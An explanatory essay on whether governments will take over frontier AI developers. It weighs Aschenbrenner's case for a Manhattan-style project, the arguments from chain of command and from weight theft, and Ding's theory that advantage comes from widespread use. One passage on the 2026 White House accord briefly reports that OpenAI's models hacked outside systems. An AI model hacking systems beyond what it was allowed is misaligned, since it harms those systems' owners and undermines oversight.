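# Secret models or widespread use: where AI advantage lies and whether states will take over its developers

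## What excludability means and why it bears on state control

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The American ones, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, belong to private shareholders. Governments buy their services and regulate them. For some years, writers on security and economics have argued over whether a government will eventually take them over, that is, acquire ownership or operational command of a developer or its models. The argument reached politics in 2026. In June, Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the AI laboratories (Fortune, 2026). In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) demanded nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that AI is a weapon of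 mass destruction and that oligarchs should not control it.

Suppose a government took a leading company's model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that make up the finished model. Weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other, so the company could keep using its own copy unless the government forbade it. The government would still lack the chips that run the model and the people who know how to build its successor, and it couldn't be sure that a foreign rival didn't have a copy too. What the government gained, and for how long, would depend on two properties that economists use to classify goods.

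### Rivalry and excludability

The economist Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), built a theory of economic growth on two properties of goods, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one party's use of it precludes another's, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Romer treats rivalry as purely a matter of technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. He gives the example of computer code, which an owner can protect through a law against copying or through encryption.

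A loaf of bread is rival, since two people cannot eat the same slice, and excludable, since the baker can keep it behind the counter. A published theorem is neither, because any number of people can use it at once and nobody can stop them. A trade secret, such as a chemical company's formula, is nonrival, because a second factory could use it without leaving less for the first. It is excludable only while it stays secret.

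A model that a company serves over the internet combines features of these cases. The company keeps the weights on its own machines, sells answers, and can cut off any customer. The weights are nonrival, but the answers come from chips, and a chip that is busy with one request cannot serve another. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore treats language models as "quasi-public goods", nonrival up to a point of congestion and excludable to a degree that the developer chooses. The two economists scored five model families from 0 to 1 on how hard it is to shut users out. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all closed services, scored 0.30 each. Llama and Qwen, whose developers let anyone download the weights, scored 0.75 and 1.00. The scores are coarse, since they are based on licences, access rules and prices, but they show that excludability can differ widely between files of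 the same kind.

Weights are always nonrival, but they are excludable only while secret. Publication or a leak ends the exclusion for good, because no court order can recall the copies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights, which can spread around the world within hours, with nuclear capability.

Nonrivalry also changes what it means to seize something. Taking a file, unlike taking a loaf of bread, gives the taker the use of it without depriving anyone else. A state that wants a secret model as a national advantage therefore has to obtain a copy and, separately, keep everyone else from having one.

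In Romer's model, output F depends on a nonrival design, A, and the rival inputs that put it to use, X. Multiplying the rival inputs by λ multiplies output by λ, with no change to the design: F(A, λX) = λF(A, X). His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a disk drive and makes 100,000 drives a year with one $10 million factory and 100 workers. To double production, it needs a second factory and 100 more workers, but no second design. For AI, A is the weights, and X is the chips, electricity and skilled operators needed to run them. A government that seizes weights, or a thief who steals them, acquires A, but what they get out of it still depends on how much X they have. A rival state with a stolen copy and a tenth of the chips can do roughly a tenth of the work with it, so the original holder loses less than the word "stolen" suggests. For some purposes, though, such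 as designing a single weapon, a tenth may be plenty.

### What a frontier developer has

A model's weights are the easiest part of a developer for a state to take, because officials could copy the file and run it elsewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands needed for training.

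Besides the finished model, a developer has unpublished methods, such as training procedures, ways of preparing data, details of model design and the results of failed experiments. Some of this exists as code and documents, which a state could also copy. But a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, writing as jhallard, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the most valuable part is tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and cannot fully write down. An improvement that depends on one company's model design may also not fit another's. The written methods can leak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes a race for AI supremacy but examines what one would require, says the United States would have to secure compute, weights and algorithmic secrets to keep its lead. It judges that developers guard the algorithmic secrets poorly, and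 perhaps the weights as well.

A state cannot own a company's staff. Romer's contrasting example was the ability to add, a skill tied to a human body. Someone who has it cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A government could replace a company's board and chief executive, but, as jhallard points out, it could not compel researchers to stay or to do their best work. It could pressure them through visas and security clearances, but many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave.

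Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, is rival, since one user's use leaves less for others. It is also physical, so its holder can keep others from using it. jhallard thinks a government could turn existing data centres over to a new user within weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. But most AI development runs on chips that developers rent from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A state that took over only a developer would therefore often acquire a lease on the chips rather than the chips themselves.

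Finally, a developer has customers who have built the model into their work. Their revenue pays for chips, and their use of the product supplies data for training the next model. A state cannot transfer these customers by decree. They stay while the service is good and dependable, and an interruption hurts them quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the company switched them off, businesses that relied on them stopped mid-task.

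### Three properties that the word blurs

People who call frontier AI "excludable" may mean that its holder can keep rivals from using it, that it sits in a few places where a government can find it, or that it will stay valuable once a government has it. An asset can have any one of these properties without the others, but a takeover for national advantage requires all three.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates each ingredient of AI for excludability and for concentration of supply. The middle columns below show its ratings, which are expert judgements from 2024 and do not cover customers. The entries for customers and on lasting value are inferences from the features of each part.

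| Part of the developer | Can its holder keep rivals out? | Does it sit in few hands? | Would it keep its value under the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Medium | High | Only until better models appear |
| Methods (rated as "algorithms") | Low | Medium | In part, since the tacit share stays with the staff |
| Staff | Medium | Medium | Only if they stay and work willingly |
| Compute | High | High | Longest, since later models need it too |
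| Customers | They can switch supplier | No | Only while the service stays competitive |

Model weights are highly concentrated but only moderately excludable. A handful of companies hold the best ones, so a government knows where to find them, but that doesn't stop someone from copying the weights and taking them elsewhere. Concentration is often mistaken for excludability in arguments for a takeover.

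It is harder to judge whether a seized model would keep its value. jhallard calls it "a depreciating asset" because within a quarter it would no longer lead the closed models, and within a year it might trail what capable hobbyists can run at home. To keep that value, the state would need the whole process that produces new models. jhallard expects coercion to damage that process as senior researchers leave, investors mark the company down and customers drift away. This is one insider's reasoning about an invented scenario in which the company is unwilling. jhallard also allows for exceptions, since reliability matters more than having the newest model for some military uses, while in cyberwarfare a small edge can matter a great deal.

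The same essay contains the best objection to its conclusion, which is that developers are trying to automate their research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people stops functioning when a government coerces it. If 15 executives oversaw largely automated research instead, the laboratory would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. Tacit knowledge would then have moved from people into software and machines, which a state can take.

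### The range of state control

A government that wants something from a developer has several options short of taking it over:

- Purchase: the state buys access on terms that both sides accept.
- Regulation: the state sets conditions on what the company may build, sell or export, or requires it to disclose information.
- Compelled supply: the state orders the company to serve it, whether or not the company agrees.
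- Minority stake: the state holds some of the shares without control. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a figure of five per cent.
- Takeover: the state owns the developer or commands its operations.

Forms of state control differ in whether they give the state the use of a model, the power to deny it to others, or both. Regulation can deny others access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, and that international access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July. The government had shut out lawful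 users worldwide without acquiring any shares in the company. An export rule does not stop spies from stealing a model, but neither does a change of ownership by itself.

A state can gain the use of a model by compelling its developer to supply it. The main American instrument for this is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between the act's powers. Giving government orders priority is routine, but forcing a company to accept a contract, or allocating its services on the president's conditions, has hardly any precedent since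 the 1950s. An order to retrain a model without its safety restrictions would have an even weaker legal basis, because it looks like a demand for a product that the company does not make. The act therefore applies more easily to an existing model than to the next one, which matters a good deal if models lose their value within months. In September Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that the act was due to expire in December 2026 and that nobody had tested such powers against frontier models.

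A takeover adds to these instruments control over the organization itself: what it trains next, whom it hires, and which secrets it keeps and how. Some observers doubt that states will want that much control. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts that governments will assert control over strategic applications without taking ownership of the underlying technology.

### The claim under test

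The claim is that a state has most reason to take over AI developers if national advantage lies in a few secret models that it can capture and keep from rivals. If advantage instead comes from millions of firms and public bodies using AI well, the state has least reason to take over developers and most reason to let private companies spread the technology.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project depends on the first condition, with atomic energy as its precedent. Jeffrey Ding's theory of how technologies shift power between nations supports the second. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers an earlier formula that multiplies an asset's importance by its spillover effects and by the degree to which nations compete over those effects. Under this formula, an asset is less strategic if its benefits pass easily to rivals,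 however important it is.

Both conditions can hold at once. A country might gain from secret models in cyberwarfare and from widespread use in its economy, and a takeover that helped with the first could damage the second. The first condition also need not lead to a takeover, since a state may get what it wants through export rules and compelled supply. And a state may take over a developer for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. For example, Ackerman objects to oligarchs holding dangerous power, and Karp complained of companies that blame AI for their layoffs. A takeover on those grounds would neither confirm nor refute the claim, which is about what a state stands to gain against other states.

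## The argument that secret models invite a state takeover

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would reach superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than humans, by about 2030, and that the United States government would by then be in charge of the work. He set out the government's part in a chapter called *The Project*, with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, as his model. The argument runs through three chapters and has five steps:

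1. Superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. A short lead, possibly of only months, could therefore settle a conflict.
3. The lead consists largely of model weights and unpublished methods, which a rival could steal.
4. Private companies cannot protect these from the spies of a determined state.
5. The government will therefore take charge.

Aschenbrenner also expects a takeover because he thinks no private executive should command a weapon of that power. This reason is unrelated to spies, and it became the more prominent of the two in 2026.

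### Why a short lead might decide a war

The military claim depends on AI speeding up research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion". Billions of automated scientists, some working on weapons, would then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost only 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000.

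A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of military technology, the gap Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War, while a lead of three months equals only two and a half years. He therefore says that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and that "mere months" could be if the intelligence explosion is rapid. In that case, the first superintelligent systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

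Unlike Iraq, a country that fell behind would still have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that the leader could counter them by using better sensors to find submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every missile. This is speculation, and he concedes that unknown scientific limits and practical difficulties could slow progress. The Gulf War is also an imperfect model for a lead in software, because the coalition had spent many years building its equipment and training people to use it. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten that delay, but building the factories would also take time.

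*AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a letter that Aschenbrenner sent to his hedge fund's investors in November 2026. In it, he argues that AI has begun to accelerate its own development and that 2027 could bring roughly three years' worth of progress. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal a year and a half of progress at the old rate. That is a substantial gap, but still far smaller than the technological gap in the Gulf War, and the estimate is for AI rather than weapons. Faisal adds that Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in his forecasts.

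Of these two claims, only the one about a short lead depends on excludability, because a lead is worth nothing if a rival can copy the model immediately. A weapon can be devastating even when several actors have it.

### What has to stay secret, and who can keep it

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says a spy would want model weights and algorithmic secrets, his term for the technical breakthroughs behind new models. He thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have done little for China, but that stealing a model that could do AI research would let China start its own intelligence explosion. He considered protecting the algorithmic secrets more urgent in 2024, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing and the methods for later models were already taking shape. He estimated that if American laboratories kept their methods to themselves,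 the advantage could be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

A thief would still need chips, so theft alone should not erase a lead. Aschenbrenner answers that China could outbuild the United States. He expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and pointed out that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has. If he is right, secrecy protects the main advantage America has left. But stolen weights are worth less to China if chips are the tighter limit, and the case for a takeover is then weaker.

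The claim that companies cannot keep these secrets has better support. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any laboratory, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of stopping theft by the most capable states. He also cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably steal them if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the probability to single digits would take, more or less, a government project. Companies also have poor incentives, because a security measure that slows research by 10 per cent hurts a company that adopts it alone, even if the country would be better off if every company did.

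But the government may be unable to keep the secrets either. Aschenbrenner's own examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that only it can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) compares the task to securing Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb in secret but Soviet spies still got in. It concludes that protecting AGI would require unprecedented security.

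RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, observes that methods are harder to protect than weights, which a developer can keep in one place. A theft would also leave little trace, whereas intelligence agencies can notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out. A government project might be compromised from the start, because it could bring in spies when it recruited from existing laboratories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which is sympathetic to the idea of such a project, judges that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory already.

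Aschenbrenner still thinks the secrets are defensible. He estimates that only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and he thinks the government could vet and monitor them. Security also needs to withstand only the effort China actually makes, and in 2024 he thought that effort was well below China's maximum. He cites trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

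However, the trading firms are private. The security argument for a takeover works only if the state can keep models secret and companies can't, even with official help. Otherwise, a takeover would either be unnecessary for security or fail to provide it. Much of the evidence supports only official help, which a government can give a company without running it. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites an earlier RAND finding that stopping well-resourced thieves may be impossible without government assistance.

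### From protection to command

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes that the government might literally nationalize the AI laboratories, though he does not expect it to seize them by force. He thinks the government is more likely to deal with them as the Defense Department deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or to form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

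These arrangements differ more than he suggests. Boeing sells aircraft to the government but runs its own affairs, so a similar contract with an AI developer would be a purchase. A merged laboratory on a guarded site, run as a project of the national security state, would be a takeover no matter who held the shares. Hastings-Woodhouse describes another route, in which the government uses the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers and officials would dispute whether the act allows this.

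Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", a forecast of what officials will do once they are frightened. But he also recommends a government project, calling it the only sane option. That recommendation requires evidence that the government would do the job better than companies, and he admits he isn't confident the government would be competent.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the forecast by pointing to other technologies. Armies cannot function without electricity, steel, explosives or computing, but in each case the American state remained a customer, and often not the largest one. The post argues that nationalizing them would have been costly and was unnecessary for keeping secrets or staying ahead. A reader replying on the forum LessWrong regards the involvement of the military and intelligence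 services as inevitable, but a Manhattan Project after nationalization as plausible and open to dispute. The reader thinks uranium enrichment favours the nuclear comparison, because it gives bomb-making a single difficult stage that governments can monitor.

The state left these industries alone partly because seizing them would not have kept the technology from rivals. A government that seized its power stations in 1900, for example, would not have denied electricity to any other country. AI resembles the bomb, which could be withheld from rivals, only if a few organizations have something that others cannot soon reproduce.

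A military project might sacrifice AI's civilian uses. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology was dual-use too. The government controlled it first and kept the weapons for itself, but private companies later built nuclear power stations. Boeing developed long-range bombers with the military, then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Likewise, he expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed.

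The order of events weakens this answer. Power stations and the 707 came after the military programmes, so secrecy delayed civilian products that did not yet exist. AI companies already have paying customers, whose work a takeover could interrupt. *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, draws the same contrast between nuclear weapons, which the government paid for from the start, and AI, which private companies developed for civilian markets. Boeing is also an awkward precedent for a takeover because it remained a private company throughout.

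### The forecast in December 2026

Much of what Aschenbrenner predicted about the technology has come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt's tally in the *New Yorker*: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies target AI companies, and AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Superintelligence may come sooner than he expected. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts thought it could arrive as soon as 2027.

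His prediction about the government has not come true so far. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, but the administration has announced no such project. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that formalizes self-regulation and leaves room for later laws. The vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

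Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast has two years left. But the government's reaction to bad news in 2026 is evidence against it. He had predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems hacking critical infrastructure, would bring the government in. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and mentions that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems. Officials had roughly the kind of warning Aschenbrenner described, but they asked the companies to police themselves.

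He explains such delays by arguing that governments act late and then all at once. American officials learned in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and began a full-scale effort only in December 1941. During Covid, his other example, Congress went from apparent indifference to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. If governments do behave like this, inaction in 2026 is weak evidence against him, and almost nothing short of inaction in 2028 could show that he was wrong.

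### Who should command such a weapon

Aschenbrenner's other reason for a takeover is that superintelligence needs what he calls a sane chain of command. He argues that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would already be doing their work. Elected governments control armies through courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for centuries, but the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed the first time they were tested.

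Other parts of Aschenbrenner's essay weaken this argument. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup, because machines can be made to obey perfectly. An elected president with the same machines would not have to worry about generals refusing orders. Aschenbrenner's remedy is to involve Congress and have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. That would preserve some checks, but the most important one in an emergency, that soldiers can refuse orders, would depend on how the project designed its systems.

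In March 2026 Ben Thompson made a blunter version of the argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay in his newsletter Stratechery. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the dispute over military use of its models. Two months earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison literally. He argued that North Korea's weapons limit what the United States can do, because they deter the kind of attack it had just made on Iran. A company with something equally powerful would, in his view, be building a power base to rival the American military, and no government would tolerate that.

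Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. He accepts that current models are nowhere near this powerful, so the argument applies to the future that Amodei predicts. The argument also supports obedience to the government more than state ownership. A company that accepted the government's terms could remain private, and destroying a company would deny its power to everyone without giving the state a model.

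Like Aschenbrenner, Thompson presents this as a description of how states behave. He distinguishes it from the democratic argument of Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who holds that elected leaders rather than executives should decide what the military does. Readers disagreed about the essay's meaning. Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations, and quoted the journalist Nilay Patel calling it a "full-throated case for fascism". Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, objects that Thompson moves from predicting that the powerful will get their way to saying that others should accept it. The essay supports Wiblin's reading, since Thompson tells Anthropic to align itself with reality and says he would rather see such power held by the government than by Amodei.

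Wiblin also doubts that the Pentagon was acting on Thompson's reasoning. He argues that a government that believed companies were building private nuclear weapons would restrain the whole industry, guard the designs against China and ask Congress for new laws. Instead, the government punished one company and accepted contract termination terms from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. His objection is persuasive about the dispute, but Thompson's prediction could still be right, because the government may start to reason that way once models are more powerful.

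Wiblin disagrees with Luckey, arguing that a democracy lets people decline work they object to. He cites a poll in which Americans favoured, by nearly two to one, letting AI companies restrict military use. Even if Luckey is right, his principle gives the military a reason to choose another supplier, as it did when it turned to OpenAI. It is a reason to take over a company only if no other supplier has a comparable model.

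The economist Noah Smith extends Thompson's argument to several companies in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. If several executives each controlled a superintelligence, they would be warlords rather than a single emperor, but governments would still be subordinate to them. Smith quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who objects that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract, and that by threatening the company's survival it told investors their property is theirs only until the government wants it. Smith replies that property rights have to give way when the state's monopoly on force is at stake.

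### If the secrets get out

Neither Thompson nor Smith assumes that the United States can keep its models from foreign rivals. Thompson expects AI to proliferate because the incentives to build more models are strong. The table below compares the security argument with the chain-of-command argument in five situations, assuming that AI is as powerful as the proponents of these arguments expect. The verdicts are inferences from the two arguments.

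| Situation | Security argument for takeover | Chain-of-command argument for takeover |
|---|---|---|
| One American company leads, and only the state could protect its secrets | Holds | Holds |
| Several American companies have equal models that foreign rivals lack | Holds, but the state must secure all of them | Holds |
| Companies can protect their secrets with some official help | Fails | Holds |
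| Foreign rivals obtain equal models whoever guards the secrets | Fails | Holds |
| Anyone can download and run an equal model | Fails | Largely fails |

The United States does not let companies own nuclear weapons, even though Russia has them too. Likewise, the US government would not want a private executive to command American AI even if rival countries had equal AI. But a takeover for that reason would settle who holds power within the United States rather than the balance of power with other countries.

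The chain-of-command argument holds only if few enough organisations have the most powerful models for a government to find and control them. If anyone could download one, seizing a developer would no longer restore the state's monopoly on force, and the government would have to control chips or how people use the models. This is in tension with Thompson's own support for open-weight models, which he favours because he thinks the best defence against AI is more AI. If open-weight models matched the closed ones, Anthropic would have no independent power base for the government to fear.

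## The argument that advantage comes from widespread use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects a long contest between the United States and China, won by the country that puts AI to use most widely. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025), he writes that American security officials are instead preparing for a short one, which the first country to build artificial general intelligence will win within a few years. If he is right, a state that seized a developer's model weights would gain little, because the advantage would lie in thousands of firms and a trained workforce.

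### How a technology makes a country powerful

Ding mainly argues against the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries, as Britain did with cotton textiles. *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (FAI), a review of his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Such a monopoly lasts only while rivals cannot copy the industry, so a government that believes the theory has good reason to guard its leading firms closely, and perhaps to own them.

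Ding argues that the largest shifts in power come from general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving for a long time and have uses in most industries, but their benefits depend on complementary inventions and changes in how people work. In the interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (EIG, 2024), he gives the example of electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo, because they kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. Productivity rose only after they rearranged their factories so that each machine had its own electric drive. Electricity also needed power stations and steam turbines, and every industry had to work out its own changes. In another interview, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser,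 2023), Ding says that such technologies have often taken four or five decades to have their full effect.

Most of the people who make these changes are little-known engineers. France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913 the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates. It still overtook Britain in productivity because it trained many mechanical engineers and spread the manufacture of interchangeable parts from sewing machines to bicycles. Ding therefore puts education at the centre of his theory. An engineering discipline turns what the best firms know into standard methods that ordinary firms can follow.

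In this account, secrecy does little for a country. Ding does not expect any one country to have all the leading firms in a field as broad as electricity or AI, and he notes that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from ideas that originate abroad. Masoud (2026) recounts in *Diffuse and Democratize* that Britain's attempt to keep its skilled steam engineers from emigrating largely failed, and industry spread anyway.

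In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book is about how technology produced Britain's lead in productivity, assuming technology was the main cause. He does not try to explain everything about why Britain became a great power. He expects economic strength to turn into military strength, but over decades. Aschenbrenner's argument is about a war that a lead of months could decide. A country could follow all of Ding's advice and still lose such a war, so the history of electricity can refute Aschenbrenner's argument only if superintelligence also takes a long time to become useful to an army.

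In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, observe that theories of military innovation focus on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They argue that steam, electricity and computing probably changed armed forces more profoundly. Their argument supports Ding's view of which technologies matter in the end, but not his view that a head start matters little.

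### Japan as a test case

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Henry Kissinger warned in the *Washington Post* that Japan's economic strength would turn into military power, and in one poll more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and for a time led in cars. Under the leading-sector theory, Japan should have become the leading economy.

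Japan came close to catching up with the United States. Ding told EIG that Japan started at about 30 per cent of American productivity and at one point narrowed the gap to 5 per cent. The gap was wider on other measures. In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews with a reply from Ding, he says Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level, and its total output at 71 per cent, in the early 1990s, before Japan stalled.

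Ding's explanation is that Japan led in making electronics but lagged in using computers, especially in services, because it trained too few software engineers. Its education ministry tried to control the software curriculum and built up a few centres of excellence, while American universities set their own courses and drew on immigrants. Owning the electronics companies outright would have given the Japanese government more control over the leading sector, but by Ding's account the country would still have lacked the engineers.

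Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, consider the case strong support for Ding because the leading-sector theory predicted an outcome that did not occur. David Kang, another reviewer, doubts that computers had much to do with the result. He points out that Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and he blames its later stagnation on a reluctance to reform. Japan's economy grew by 0.97 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, from $4.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion. At 3 per cent a year it would have reached about $11 trillion. Ding replies that power depends on both the size and the efficiency of an economy, and that Japan was a real challenger on both.

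His reply deals with population better than with reform, and he lists fiscal and monetary policy among the reasons for the slowdown. The Japanese case is good evidence that leading in a few glamorous industries isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the spread of computers made the difference, because so much else went wrong in Japan at the same time. Ding's book also includes a statistical comparison across many countries, which helps show that the pattern isn't peculiar to Japan.

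### A formula for strategic assets

Three years before the book, Ding and Dafoe proposed a way to identify the goods and technologies that deserve attention from the highest levels of a state:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

"Nationalization" here means the degree to which an asset's wider effects are rivalrous between nations, that is, benefit or harm one country rather than its competitors. It does not refer to state ownership.

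An asset's importance is how useful it is to an economy or an armed force. Freight transport, for example, is more important than high fashion. An externality is an effect that a company or a branch of the military leaves out of its decisions because the benefit or harm falls on others. Companies invest too little in basic research, for instance, because they cannot capture all the gains. Rivalry between nations is low for basic medical research because the benefits easily reach other countries.

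Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. Infantry platoons cannot do without the M240 machine gun, so its importance is 1. But most countries can easily build or buy one, so a defence ministry needs no special help from the head of government to get enough of them. The externality is therefore 0, and nations have nothing to compete over, so the strategic level is 1 × 0 × 0 = 0. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building together, scores zero for a different reason. No company could afford to build a competitor, so the externality is large, but the gains will go to many countries at once, which makes its score 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

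| Asset | Importance | Externality | Rivalry between nations | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publications in basic science | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ITER | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft engines since 1945 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated circuits since 1980 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ones and zeros are a simplification, since each factor can take any value in between. Nobody can measure the factors precisely, so the formula is more useful for finding a missing condition than for ranking assets.

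Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an important externality can arise. In the first, which they call the cumulative logic, early success makes later success easier through economies of scale or learning by doing, and newcomers face high barriers. For example, Chinese aircraft engine makers still trail the leaders despite government support. American organizations have accumulated so much of the knowledge needed to build stealth fighters that, according to research Ding and Dafoe cite, a rival could not acquire it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

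Under the infrastructure logic, an asset improves many parts of an economy or a military, but no investor collects the whole benefit. Railways improved American manufacturing and farming, and radar improved air defence where the services worked together. Germany had the more advanced radar at first, but its navy shared nothing with its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up to meet them. Britain built its less advanced radar into a system that told fighter pilots where to go.

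The dependency logic applies to something essential that has few substitutes and few suppliers. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates. Germany needed them for explosives, and a British blockade cut off its supply. Individual buyers had no reason to consider that risk when ordering.

AI involves all three logics, but Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most central. If AI transforms many industries over a long period, private investors will capture only part of the gain and will invest too little. They cite a study of six general-purpose technologies which found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up commercial development. Their argument therefore supports public spending on training, standards and access to computers, none of which requires the state to own a developer. They also warn that a government's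 own failures may do more harm than the market failure it set out to correct.

They think dependency has received too much of the attention. In 2021 American companies held about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, so the US government could hurt China by cutting off sales. But China would then buy from European and Japanese competitors, and the American companies would lose the revenue that kept them ahead.

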